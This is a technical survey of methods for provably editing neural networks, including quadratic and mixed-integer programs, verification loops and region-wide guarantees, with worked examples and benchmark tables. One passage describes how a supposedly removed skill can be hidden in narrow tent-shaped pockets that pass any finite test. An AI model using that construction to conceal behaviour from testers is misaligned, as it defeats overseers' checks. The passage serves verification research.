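| 3 × 100 | 1.3, 31.5, 5 s | 2.1, 23.3, 187 s | 0, 0, 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.7, 19.1, 92 s | 9.6, 9.2, 11 s | 0, 0, 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.4, 24.7, 372 s | 3.9, 6.6, 15 s | 0, 0, 15,356 s |

Editing the ordinary network gave better results on both measures in every case, although the two-copy method was faster on the deeper networks. The extra biases may explain part of the difference, and so may the choice of layer, since the two methods edited the same layer only on the 9 × 100 network. REASSURE again changed only what it had to. A lookup table of the 100 correct answers achieved the same scores of zero in under a second.

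REASSURE's patches are also large. On the smallest of these networks, which has 89,610 parameters (weights and biases), each patched region adds another 164,851. When Tao and colleagues used it to patch 500 regions of a nine-layer network, the patched network had 318 million parameters and took a minute to classify one image. They also found a gap in its guarantee. If two listed inputs in the same region have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns a faulty network instead of reporting failure. Patches are smaller on networks with few inputs. In Fu and Li's aircraft example, each patched region added about 66 parameters to a network of roughly 3,000.

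Tao and colleagues compared their method with the two-copy method on two larger image classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million). The task was to correct 50 misclassified photographs. Their method took 49 minutes on ResNet152 and 61 on VGG19, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively. Their implementation of the two-copy method ran out of memory on both networks.

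The added inequalities rule out some edits that would have worked. Tao and colleagues give an example with a one-input network that must output at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. In the original network, all three inputs lie on one straight piece of the function. While they do, the middle output is the average of the outer two, so it cannot exceed 0.45 if those two meet their limits. The two-copy network cannot meet this specification because its switches cannot move. An ordinary network can meet it if an edit moves the bend between the inputs. Tao and colleagues found such an edit by telling the solver to give the input 2.5 the ReLU states that the network has at 1.5.

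They had to supply those states themselves, because solving for them in the program would bring back the 0-or-1 unknowns, one for each ReLU on each listed input.

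## Mixed-integer quadratic programs that also protect performance, 2021–2024

Majd and colleagues used 0-or-1 unknowns to let the solver choose each ReLU's state. They also changed the objective to minimize the network's error on sample data as well as the size of the edit. The result is a *mixed-integer quadratic program* (MIQP), which has a quadratic objective, linear constraints and some unknowns that must be whole numbers. Two years later, Tao and colleagues avoided the 0-or-1 unknowns by fixing each ReLU's state in advance.

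### A small change with a large effect

Majd and colleagues argue for the new objective with a tiny classifier that has two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two labels. Their example doesn't work with the numbers as printed, because the edit leaves the misclassified input misclassified and does not disturb the other one. It does work if the second weight matrix is transposed and the second input is (100, 2) instead of (100, 20). With those corrections, the hidden values are

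h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2) and h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11),

and the two labels score 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2 and h₁ − h₂ − 1. The edit raises a single weight, the 0.01 in h₂, to 0.02.

| Input | Correct label | Scores before the edit | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | first | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
| (100, 2) | second | 16.68 and 18.31 | 18.68 and 17.31 |

After the edit, the network classifies the first input correctly but misclassifies the second. The edit is barely larger than the 0.0096 increase needed to correct the first input by changing this weight alone. But the network multiplies the change by x₁, so the sum inside h₂ rises by 0.09 for the input (9, 0), from just below zero to just above it, and by 1 for (100, 2). Each unit of h₂ shifts the balance between the labels by 3.

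A preservation constraint on (100, 2) would have ruled this edit out. Majd and colleagues instead account for such inputs in the objective through a sum of squared differences between the network's outputs and the training targets.

For the three-weight classifier from the first section, the smallest L-infinity edit for input A left the third weight's change undetermined, so input B could end up on either side of zero. The solver can determine that change by also minimizing the squared change in B's score. That score changes by d₂ + d₃, and d₂ is 0.2, so the solver sets d₃ to −0.2 and B's score stays at −0.2. In this case, protecting B does not increase the largest weight change, which is still 0.2.

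A constraint that protects an input either holds or makes the program infeasible. A squared-error term can never make the program infeasible, but minimizing it may leave a large error on one sample to avoid small errors on many others, and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Hsu and colleagues criticize fine-tuning because it does not constrain any single prediction, and the same criticism applies to the squared-error term. Squared error suits controllers because their outputs are numbers, such as a speed or an angle, with no label to preserve, but it requires training data, which an engineer may no longer have.

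### The full program

Suppose the engineer frees the weights and biases of one layer and supplies N sample inputs, some of them from the repair set. Let yₙ be the network's output for sample n and tₙ its target. The program is

minimize Σₙ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ,

where δ limits the change to every free weight and bias, and so stands for the edit's L-infinity size. The loss is a sum over all samples and δ is a single number with no weighting factor, so with hundreds of samples the loss will usually dominate, and δ mostly settles ties between edits that fit the data equally well.

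The remaining constraints describe the network itself. Each ReLU from the edited layer onward receives a weighted sum z, and the program splits it into two non-negative parts, z = x − s. The ReLU's output is x, and s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero. This is correct only if at least one of the two is zero, since otherwise a sum of −5 could split into x = 2 and s = 7. The program enforces that with an unknown φ that must be 0 or 1:

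x ≤ Uφ and s ≤ −L(1 − φ).

U is an upper bound on z, and L is a negative lower bound. If φ is 1, s must be zero and the ReLU outputs z. If φ is 0, x must be zero and the ReLU is off. Every sample needs its own x, s and φ for each of these ReLUs, because the same ReLU can be on for one input and off for another.

Finally, the outputs of the repair samples must satisfy the specification, which Majd and colleagues assume consists of linear equations and inequalities. They note that it may contradict the targets. For example, a safety limit may rule out a target output in the training data. The output must then stay within the limit, and minimizing the loss brings it as close to the target as possible.

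Once a program has 0/1 unknowns, it can also express a choice between rules. To require that either u ≤ 3 or v ≤ 5, add an unknown ψ and write

u ≤ 3 + M(1 − ψ) and v ≤ 5 + Mψ,

with M large enough that adding it makes an inequality harmless. Setting ψ to 1 enforces the limit on u, and setting it to 0 enforces the limit on v. If the choice depends only on the input, no extra unknown is necessary, because the engineer can work out in advance which rule applies to each sample.

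### Finding the bounds

In optimization, inequalities with constants like U, L and M are called *big-M constraints*. The constants must be large enough not to exclude valid solutions, but large constants make the program slow to solve. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), in which Majd and colleagues edited the controller of a prosthetic leg, computes the constants by interval arithmetic. It finds the lowest and highest value that each sum can take, then passes those ranges to the next layer.

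The toy network from the first section shows the procedure. For the input (3, 4), the network's first hidden sum is −5 plus 3 times one weight change and 4 times another. If no weight may change by more than 1, this sum lies between −12 and 2, and the second hidden sum, which starts at 2, lies between −5 and 9. After the ReLUs, the hidden values lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 9. The first output subtracts the second hidden value from the first, so it lies between −9 and 2.

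These bounds require a cap on the weight changes before solving begins, since unlimited changes would leave the sums unbounded. With a cap of 0.5, the first hidden sum can't rise above −1.5, so that ReLU is off and needs no 0/1 unknown. But label 1 can win on this input only if some weight changes by more than 5/7, so the same cap makes the program infeasible, which proves only that no edit within the cap works.

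Loose bounds slow the solver down because of how it handles the 0/1 unknowns. The usual method, branch and bound, first lets each φ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary convex QP. If the solution contains a fractional φ, the solver splits the problem in two, with that φ set to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and solves each. It discards a branch when the relaxed QP there is infeasible or has a higher minimum than the best solution found so far with every φ equal to 0 or 1.

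When φ can take fractional values, the relaxed program can give a ReLU the wrong output. With its weights unchanged, the toy network's first hidden unit has a sum of −5, so its correct output is 0. With the bounds −12 and 2, the relaxed program can set φ to one half and give the unit an output of up to 1. If the engineer had skipped the interval arithmetic and used −1,000 and 1,000, the output could be as high as 497.5. The relaxed solution would then be a poor guide to the real network, and the solver would have to split many more times before it could discard anything. The bounds from interval arithmetic also get looser from layer to layer, because the method allows every value in a layer to reach its extreme at the same time.

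### Counting the unknowns

If the engineer edits the last layer, no ReLU comes after the edited weights, so the program needs no 0/1 unknowns for ReLUs. The outputs are linear in those weights, which makes the squared loss a convex quadratic function of them. With a linear specification, the MIQP is then an ordinary QP. It differs from the QP in the first section in G, the matrix of the objective's quadratic coefficients. In that section G was the identity matrix, so the objective penalized changes to all weights at the same rate. Here the samples' hidden values determine G, so the quadratic term penalizes a weight change only if it moves the outputs on the sample data. The term δ keeps the solver from making very large changes in directions that the samples never use.

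For a hidden layer, the program is also a convex QP once every φ is fixed, because the later layers have fixed weights and each ReLU either passes its sum on or outputs zero. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of φ values.

With 150 samples and hidden layers of 32 nodes, editing the last hidden layer creates 150 × 32 = 4,800 integer variables. Editing the layer before it creates 9,600, because the changes can switch ReLUs in both layers. Majd and colleagues write that the number of integer variables grows by a power of two with each step backward, but in their program that number grows only in proportion to the number of layers, while the number of on-off combinations grows exponentially. Interval bounds can fix some of the on-off states in advance, which reduces the number of integer variables.

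Protecting performance also increases the computation. The loss depends on the network's output for every training sample, so each sample adds its own set of unknowns, even if no specification applies to it.

Editing two layers at once would multiply unknown weights together, which would make the constraints nonlinear even when every ReLU's state is known. The problem would then no longer be a mixed-integer quadratic program, so Majd and colleagues edit a single layer and accept that changing several might give a better result.

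### Four tests from 2021

Majd and colleagues first edited a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each, trained to rotate the points of a square by 45 degrees. The specification required all outputs to lie within a diamond-shaped area that excluded some of the correct answers. Their next test used a model of a six-joint industrial robot arm. The network predicted the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and the specification required one coordinate of that position to be at most 0.5 because a human worker might be in the space beyond.

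| Network | Samples | Layer edited | 0/1 unknowns for ReLUs | Largest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, two hidden layers of 3 | 200 | first hidden | 1,200 | 0.391 |
| | | second hidden | 600 | 0.441 |
| | | last | 0 | 0.761 |
| Robot arm, three hidden layers of 20 | 500 | third hidden | 10,000 | 0.576 |
| | | last | 0 | 0.802 |

In both tests, editing a hidden layer left a smaller prediction error than editing the last layer, and required smaller weight changes. In the rotation test, the error was similar for the two hidden layers, but the solver found a solution faster for the later one. These results suggest trying the last hidden layer first when editing the last layer leaves too much error. But two small networks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the largest weight change is hard to compare across layers whose inputs differ in scale.

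The robot-arm test also shows less about safety than it seems to, because the network only predicts where the tip is. Limiting a network's outputs makes a machine safer only when those outputs control it. Here, if the joint angles put the tip at 0.7, the edited network wrongly predicts a position of 0.5 or less, and the arm is still in the worker's space.

The third test again used ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The rule required one network to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn throughout a certain range of inputs. Majd and colleagues required both permitted advisories to beat all three others, which is stricter than necessary but linear, so it avoids an extra 0/1 unknown. They used a verification tool to find two clusters of inputs that broke the rule and corrected each cluster with a last-layer edit. The largest weight changes in the two edits were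 about 0.0001 and 0.001.

In the fourth test, a network with two hidden layers of ten nodes steered a simulated mobile robot toward a goal. Majd and colleagues wanted the robot to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.2 that had not been there during training. This requirement applies to the whole trajectory, but the program's constraints must be inequalities on individual outputs, so they converted the requirement using a *control barrier function* h, here the squared distance from the obstacle's center minus 0.2². This function is positive outside the obstacle and zero at its edge. The constraint is that h may fall no faster than γh per unit of time, for some constant γ, so that it can approach zero but never cross it.

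For a known position and heading, the rate of change of h is linear in the robot's speed, so each sampled state gives one linear inequality. If the robot is heading straight for the center of the obstacle, the inequality limits its speed to 0.48γ at a distance of 1, about 0.08γ at 0.3, and zero at the edge. A similar inequality kept the robot moving toward the goal, and a slack variable relaxed this inequality when it conflicted with the first. After a last-layer edit based on 100 reference trajectories, the simulated trajectories avoided the obstacle, and far from it the robot behaved much as before. The largest weight change was 2.45, thousands of times larger than in the aircraft test.

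The barrier argument guarantees safety only if the inequality holds at every state the robot passes through. The program enforces the inequality only at the sampled states, so the evidence for safety between them comes from the simulation.

### A prosthetic ankle

The most thorough test of the MIQP involved a powered lower-leg prosthesis. A manufacturer cannot easily write rules for how a particular person's ankle should move, so Majd's team trained a network on examples of walking and used its output to control the ankle. Such a network can give abrupt or extreme commands on inputs unlike those in its training data.

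*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* tries three kinds of constraint on a network with hidden layers of 32 nodes. The first sets fixed limits on the output, the second makes the permitted output depend on the input, and the third is conditional and needs the extra 0/1 unknowns described above. For each constraint, the team computed the edit from 150 samples and tested it on 2,000 others. They compared the edited network with fine-tuning, full retraining, and REASSURE, the method that adds local patches.

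The program guarantees the constraint only for the samples it contains, so its performance on the 2,000 test samples depends on generalization. On the conditional constraint, an edit computed from 150 samples corrected 93% of the faulty test samples, compared with 72% for fine-tuning and 76% for retraining, both of which adjust the whole network. The text describes the advantage as "almost 30%", which fits the ratio of 93 to 72, but the gaps are 21 and 17 percentage points. The edit left 7% of the faults uncorrected, which matters because a person stands on the device.

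For two of the three constraints, no edit of the last layer was feasible. Majd and colleagues had also found in 2021 that last-layer edits were sometimes infeasible when hidden-layer edits were not. This may be because the last layer has fewer weights to change. With 32 hidden nodes, it has only 33 weights and biases for each output, and they have to satisfy the constraints on all the repair samples at once. A hidden layer of 32 nodes that follows another of the same width has 1,056, and changing them can also switch ReLUs on or off. The team therefore could not use the easy convex program for those two constraints and needed the 0/1 unknowns.

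Those unknowns limit the size of the network that can be edited. In a test with 256 nodes per layer and 1,000 samples, each hidden layer from the edited one onward added up to 256,000 unknowns. The team stopped the solver after 10 hours and kept the best feasible edit it had found. This edit still satisfies the specification on every repair sample, because the solver accepts only solutions that meet all the constraints, but there is no proof that it has the lowest possible objective value. The team also reduced the problem by letting the solver edit only part of a layer, in one case 10 of its 64 nodes.

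The team then tested edited controllers on the device in 10-minute walks with one healthy subject, covering two of the three constraints. The tests show that a network edited in this way can run a real prosthesis for that long, but not how the controller would suit someone who has lost a leg or how much the results vary between people.

A companion workshop paper, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023), uses the same program and adds a verifier that checks the edited network on inputs beyond the listed samples. DaitTan's Python package *NNRepLayer* implements the method. It accepts TensorFlow and PyTorch networks and passes the quadratic program to a commercial solver.

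### When the samples miss what matters

An outside group later tested whether Majd and colleagues' last-layer edit preserved behavior it was supposed to leave alone. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) divided the possible starting states of two simulated machines into small regions and used a verifier to find those from which the original controller provably succeeded. They then applied several repair methods, including the last-layer edit, and counted how many of those proofs still held.

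On an underwater vehicle that had to stay within a certain distance of a pipe, the edit broke none of the verified regions. The other test was a standard exercise in which a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. There the edit repaired 4.8% of the failing regions and broke 89.1% of the verified ones. The only other imitation-based repair in the comparison, a similar method that retrains all layers, broke 91.3% of the verified regions.

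The training data explain much of this. Both methods need examples of correct behavior, which Lu and colleagues generated with a separate planning algorithm. For the underwater vehicle, the planner corrected 471 failing starts and supplied 14,130 data points. For the car, it corrected only 2 of 8,173 failing starts, which gave 220 data points. All of these points came from starts where the original controller had failed, so the squared loss did not cover the starts where it had succeeded. In 2021, Majd and colleagues had drawn half of their samples from the original training domain to prevent this.

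The result is therefore a poor measure of what the MIQP can do with suitable data. It does confirm that the loss protects behavior only where samples represent it. Generating the examples took 3,103 seconds for the vehicle and 2,513 for the car, while computing either edit took less than a second.

### Replacing the solver with gradient descent

By 2024 Majd had stopped using the MIQP for larger problems. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2024) introduced SARP, a method that can edit several layers at once, works with any differentiable activation function, and uses no 0/1 unknowns. Its constraints can also apply to the consequences of the repaired network's output. A second network, the predictive model, estimates what will happen if the robot takes a given action, such as whether it will hit a wall, and the specification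 sets limits on that estimate.

A limit on the output of a second network is nonlinear in the first network's weights, so SARP uses the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which moves the constraints into the objective. It minimizes this objective by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. For each sample, the objective includes a linear penalty λg and a quadratic penalty (μ/2)g², where g is the amount by which the sample violates its constraint, or zero if it complies. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation and multiplies μ by a constant. It stops when every sample complies.

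A one-weight example shows why the method uses both a linear and a squared penalty. Suppose we want the smallest edit d that is at least 1, so we minimize ½d² subject to d ≥ 1. With only the squared penalty and μ = 5, the minimum is at d = 5/6, and no finite μ moves it to 1. Crammer and colleagues found the same shortfall with squared slack. Adding a linear penalty with coefficient 1 moves the minimum to exactly 1.

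SARP also measures performance differently. Its objective includes the squared difference between the edited and original networks' outputs, whereas the MIQP used the difference between the edited network's outputs and the training targets. SARP's objective therefore directly reflects the aim behind the 2021 argument, which was to keep the network's behavior the same regardless of how its weights change.

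In exchange, SARP loses the solver's guarantees. Gradient descent may settle in a local minimum, and as with fine-tuning, a failure does not show whether a suitable edit exists. If the algorithm stops, every sample complies, but compliance with constraints on consequences is judged only by the predictive model. In WARP, Hsu and colleagues later took an intermediate approach, solving a QP for a linearized network at each step.

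The main test used a simulated robot that had to reach rooms in a hospital without coming within 0.3 meters of an obstacle. Its controller had two hidden layers of 256 nodes, the width at which the MIQP had run for 10 hours. The comparison methods were constrained policy optimization (CPO) and a safety layer, two forms of reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. Each had two reward schemes, and the table gives results for the one with which the robot reached the goal more often.

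| Controller | Reached the goal | Safe samples | Simulated robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7% | 74.4% | 0.5 h |
| SARP, squared penalty only | 89.8% | 92.7% | 3.5 h |
| SARP, both charges | 98.1% | 97.8% | 3.5 h |
| CPO, short training | 75.0% | 97.2% | 3.5 h |
| Safety layer, short training | 78.2% | 99.8% | 6.5 h |
| CPO, long training | 96.8% | 99.7% | 25.5 h |
| Safety layer, long training | 94.1% | 99.9% | 24.5 h |

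SARP reached the goal most often and needed far less robot time than the methods that came close to it. The two long-trained alternatives were safer, with the robot too close to an obstacle in 0.3% and 0.1% of samples, compared with 2.2% for SARP. When the predictive model's accuracy fell below 96%, the robot reached the goal less than 90% of the time, although more than 94% of samples remained safe.

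The second test again used the prosthesis, with a rule that the MIQP could not have expressed as a linear constraint on the controller's output. Pressure on the heel had to stay below 50 newtons per square centimeter, and the predictive model estimated that pressure from the leg's movements and the planned ankle angles. In one version the controller received no pressure readings, so the wearer would not need a set of expensive sensors. A separate edit limited how fast the ankle could turn.

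On test data, the edits corrected at least 99% of the unsafe samples in every version. They also increased the controller's error on originally safe samples, by 2% when it had pressure readings, by 30% when it did not, and by 7% with the limit on turning speed. In walking tests with one subject, the measured pressure and turning speed stayed within their limits.

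## From listed inputs to whole regions, 2021–2026

Most of the programs described so far guarantee a network's outputs only for listed inputs, so an edit can satisfy a rule at two inputs and break it halfway between them.

An edit can satisfy the constraints at every listed input and still break the rule between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's example network has three units, and its output is −x for x between 0 and 1 and −1 for larger x. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, but the engineer lists only the two endpoints. The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5, which is allowed, and −1 at x = 1.5, which is too low. One of the smallest edits in L1 norm lowers the second unit's weight from 1 to 0.867. The outputs at the endpoints become −0.433 and −0.8, so both constraints hold, but the output at x = 1 is −0.867, which is still too low.

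A longer list narrows the gaps but never closes them. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove this for edits that are meant to remove a skill from a network. Their proof hides the skill between the test inputs with three ReLUs. For example, the expression

ReLU(x − 0.504) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.506)

is zero everywhere except between 0.504 and 0.506, where it rises to a peak of 0.001 and falls again. Multiply it by 1,000, subtract 0.5, and the result is positive only between 0.4995 + 0.005 and 0.5005 + 0.005, that is, from 0.5045 to 0.5055. A tester who tries every multiple of 0.01 sees only negative values and concludes that the skill is gone. Whatever finite list of tests someone chooses, a tent like this fits between them. The theorem covers testers who choose each input in light of earlier answers, but not those who test at random or inspect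 the weights.

Such pockets also arise without anyone planting them. In three of 160 small models with four or five inputs, Uddin and Mazumder's team found that the edit passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random tests, but the skill survived in part of the input space. These pockets took up less than about 1.5 millionths of the space, so a random input would almost never land in one, but an attacker searching for one might find it.

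Pointwise edits often carry over to similar inputs. In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, an edit to limit a prosthetic ankle's turning speed corrected 98% of the faulty test samples and broke 0.19% of the safe ones. Retraining did about as well. These rates were measured on test samples and don't guarantee correct outputs across a whole region. An engineer can get that guarantee by alternating edits with verification, by working through every linear piece of the network, or by bounding the outputs over the whole region as functions of the new weights.

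### Alternating edits with verification

The prosthesis team used a loop much like the one Goldberger and colleagues ran in 2020, computing each edit with the mixed-integer program from the previous section. The verifier searches the target region for inputs that still break the rule, and any it finds become the repair set for the next edit. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no such inputs remain. The guarantee comes entirely from that last proof, so the verifier must be *sound*, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe region as safe.

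The team tried the loop on a rule that kept the ankle angle within a fixed range. They started from inputs known to cause violations and considered a box around each one, in which every coordinate could move by up to a given radius. They then measured the share of boxes with no remaining violations. At radius 0.5, the share was 100% after one round. At radius 1, it was 88% after the second round and 100% after the third. The rule remains unproved outside these boxes.

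As printed, the algorithm passes only the newest counterexamples to the next edit. An edit could therefore undo an earlier correction, and the verifier would have to find the old failure again. Goldberger and colleagues avoided this by keeping every failure on the list.

Even a loop that keeps every failure may run forever. Suppose a network has one free constant d, which starts at 0, and its output x − d must be at most zero for every x from 0 to 1. The smallest d that works is 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, a single edit solves the problem. But a verifier may return any violation it finds, and if it always returns the input halfway between d and 1, the edits set d to ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, never reaching 1.

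In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) studied whether the repair loop ends. They proved that it does for some simpler models, such as linear regression, and showed that it need not end in a more general setting, but they left the question open for neural networks. They also used their analysis to build a repair algorithm for linear regression based on quadratic programming.

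A margin helps the loop end. If each listed input must satisfy the example's rule with 0.01 to spare, the halfway verifier finds no more violations after six edits. More generally, a margin guarantees that the loop ends if the free weights are capped, the outputs change at a limited rate as the weights change, and every old counterexample stays on the list. Each new edit must then correct all the earlier failures by at least the margin, so its weights must differ from those of every failed edit by at least some fixed distance. Only finitely many points that far apart fit inside the cap, so the loop ends with either a verified network or an infeasible program. However, the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of free weights.

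Loops can also end quickly in practice. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) ran two loops on simulated cruise control, making the edits by fine-tuning instead of with a solver. Both produced certified controllers, one in an average of 25 seconds and the other in about 29 minutes. But the fine-tuning was far from local, changing 97% of the actions of one type of controller and 48% of the other's.

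### Working through the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur get a guarantee for a whole region from a single linear program. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a linear function on a polytope takes its highest and lowest values at the corners. So if a polytope lies within one linear piece and the outputs at its corners satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the outputs everywhere inside it do too. The method cuts the region along the borders of the network's linear pieces and treats the corners of every resulting polytope as ordinary listed inputs. This works because editing their two-copy network doesn't move these borders.

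In the three-unit network, the region from 0.5 to 1.5 contains one border, at x = 1. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and 1 counts twice because an edit can make the output jump there. With Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ as before, the four outputs that must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 are

- −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ at 0.5,
- −1 − Δ₂ at 1, approached from below,
- −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ at 1, approached from above,
- −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ at 1.5.

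The upper limit at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the lower limit just below 1 requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₂ must equal −0.2. The other changes can stay at zero. The output then falls from −0.4 at 0.5 to −0.8 at 1 and rises to −0.7 at 1.5, which satisfies the rule throughout.

This method is complete as well as sound. If the program for a layer is infeasible, no edit of that layer in the two-copy network satisfies the rule over the region. Its drawback is the number of corners. In a typical network with m units, the number of linear pieces that cross an n-dimensional region grows roughly as m to the power n. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the pieces only for lines and planes.

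A line can still be a useful region. In one test, each line ran from a clear image of a digit to the same image covered in fog, so it contained every intermediate amount of fog. For 100 lines, the program had 16,024 corners. Editing the last layer took 18 seconds and made the network correct at every point on all 100 lines. It raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 46 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 5.9. Editing the second-to-last layer took 11 minutes and lowered accuracy on clear digits by only 2.4 points. Fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate took under two seconds, raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2, but it did not guarantee correct results between the sampled points. With another learning rate, accuracy on clear digits fell by 31 points.

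In the aircraft example, the guarantee covers only a small part of the region where the rule applies. That region is five-dimensional, so Sotoudeh and Thakur chose ten two-dimensional slices of it, which produced over 150,000 corners. The rule allowed either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express that choice, so at each corner they required the advisory that the original network had scored higher. The edited network provably obeys the rule on the ten slices. Outside them, it still broke the rule on 290 of 5,466 inputs where the original network had broken it.

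The single-network method of Tao and colleagues can handle a region if all its corners share the same ReLU states. The network is then linear over the whole region, so constraints at the corners are enough. This avoids listing the linear pieces, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

### Bounds that depend on the new weights

A verifier can avoid counting pieces or corners by bounding each unit's value, most simply with the interval arithmetic from the previous section. Verifiers normally compute these bounds for known weights. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Zhe Tao and Aditya Thakur present PREPARED, a method that writes the bounds with the new weights as unknowns, so that solving a linear program both finds the weights and proves the rule.

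For example, suppose a single unit computes ReLU(wx) with w = 0.8, and its output must lie between 0.3 and 1 for every x from 1 to 2. The output currently reaches 1.6.

1. For a given w, the largest value of wx over the region is the larger of w and 2w. The program adds an unknown H with H ≥ w and H ≥ 2w, so H is an upper bound whatever w turns out to be.
2. The ReLU cannot raise its output above the larger of H and zero. Adding H ≥ 0 makes H an upper bound on the output too.
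3. The smallest value of wx is the smaller of w and 2w. An unknown G with G ≤ w and G ≤ 2w is a lower bound on it, and also on the output, since a ReLU never outputs less than it receives.
4. The rule becomes H ≤ 1 and G ≥ 0.3.

Together these inequalities require w to be between 0.3 and 0.5. The smallest edit sets w to 0.5, and the output then ranges from 0.5 to 1 over the region. The program has two bounds for the unit, however many inputs the region contains.

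The same scheme also handles later layers with fixed weights. The upper bound on a weighted sum combines the upper bounds of the units with positive weights and the lower bounds of the units with negative weights, so it is linear in the unknowns. The number of unknowns and constraints grows with the size of the edited part of the network, not with the number of its linear pieces.

The lower bound on a ReLU is difficult to encode because it is the larger of G and zero. A number is at most that bound if it is at most G or at most zero, and an exact program would need a 0-or-1 unknown to represent this choice. A linear program has to use a single straight line below the ReLU instead, such as G itself or zero. G is exact if the unit stays on and too low if it turns off, and the reverse is true of zero.

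Separate ranges also ignore how units vary together. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) for x from 1 to 2, and the network outputs their difference. The output is always zero, but each unit's range is 1 to 2, so the bounds allow any difference from −1 to 1. If the rule limits the output to 0.5, a program with these bounds will edit a network that already satisfies the rule. Tighter bounds that include such relations need more constraints and take longer to compute.

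A returned edit is valid even if the bounds are loose, because the real outputs always lie inside them. But loose bounds can make the edit larger than necessary, or make the program infeasible when a suitable edit exists. PREPARED gives up the completeness of the corner method so that it can handle regions with many dimensions. On networks from the annual verification competition that violated a property, it took at most 45 seconds to find an edit that made the network provably satisfy the property. Tao and Thakur also used it on image classifiers and on BERT, a Transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences, to make them robust to small changes in their inputs.

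### Limits on the gradient

Some rules concern how fast the output changes rather than its value. Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presented ProGrad, a method for putting linear constraints on the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input.

Ordinarily the gradient of a ReLU network is a difficult function of its weights, because it multiplies the weights of successive layers together and jumps when a ReLU switches. ProGrad removes both problems as Tao and colleagues did for outputs in 2023, by freeing only one layer's weights and the biases and holding each ReLU in a chosen state. The gradient is then linear in the free weights. In the three-unit network at x = 1.5, the second and third units are on, and the gradient is

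−(1 + Δ₂) + (1 + Δ₃) = Δ₃ − Δ₂.

It is zero before the edit. The smallest edit in L2 norm that raises it to at least 0.2 sets Δ₂ to −0.1 and Δ₃ to 0.1.

ProGrad's guarantee covers listed inputs rather than regions. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece, so a limit that holds at one input holds across the piece that contains it, but the program does not control how large that piece is. With smooth activation functions, the guarantee does not extend beyond the listed inputs.

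In one test, a smooth network learned a curve whose slope at x must stay between −x and x. After ordinary training, the network's slope fell outside this range at 4.3% of the samples. A ten-second edit removed every violation at the samples and reduced the mean squared error of the output from 0.00174 to 0.000015.

Tao and Thakur also applied ProGrad to language models, where gradients can serve as explanations. A method called integrated gradients averages gradients along a path of inputs to score how much each word fragment contributed to an answer. Tao and Thakur took 100 sentences whose sentiment a small model had misjudged and required the small model's scores to lie within 0.05 of a larger model's.

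| Model | Scores within the limit: before, best fine-tuning, ProGrad | Accuracy: before, after ProGrad | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25%, 53%, 100% | 60.6%, 60.7% | 9 min |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 27%, 32%, 100% | 85.9%, 88.2% | 28 min |

On Qwen, one kind of fine-tuning reached higher accuracy (89.2%), but only 30% of the scores then met the limit. The models are far larger than any for which the methods above have given region guarantees. ProGrad can edit them because it lets only the last few layers change and imposes no constraints between the listed inputs.

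### Grids with a margin

A tent-shaped function that rises between test inputs can pass any finite test, but it must be steep to rise far between two nearby inputs. If an engineer knows a limit on a function's steepness, called a *Lipschitz constant*, checking a finite grid can prove a bound for a whole region. Suppose a function changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every point in the region lies within 0.05 of a grid point. The function's value at any point is then at most 0.1 above its value at the nearest grid point, so if it is at most −0.1 at every grid point, it is at most zero throughout the region.

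*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a linear program on this principle. The program edits a *barrier certificate*, a second network whose output B is used to prove that a controller is safe. B must be at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. From each safe state, the next value of B must be at most λ times its current value, for a fixed λ between 0 and 1. B therefore stays at or below zero from any starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

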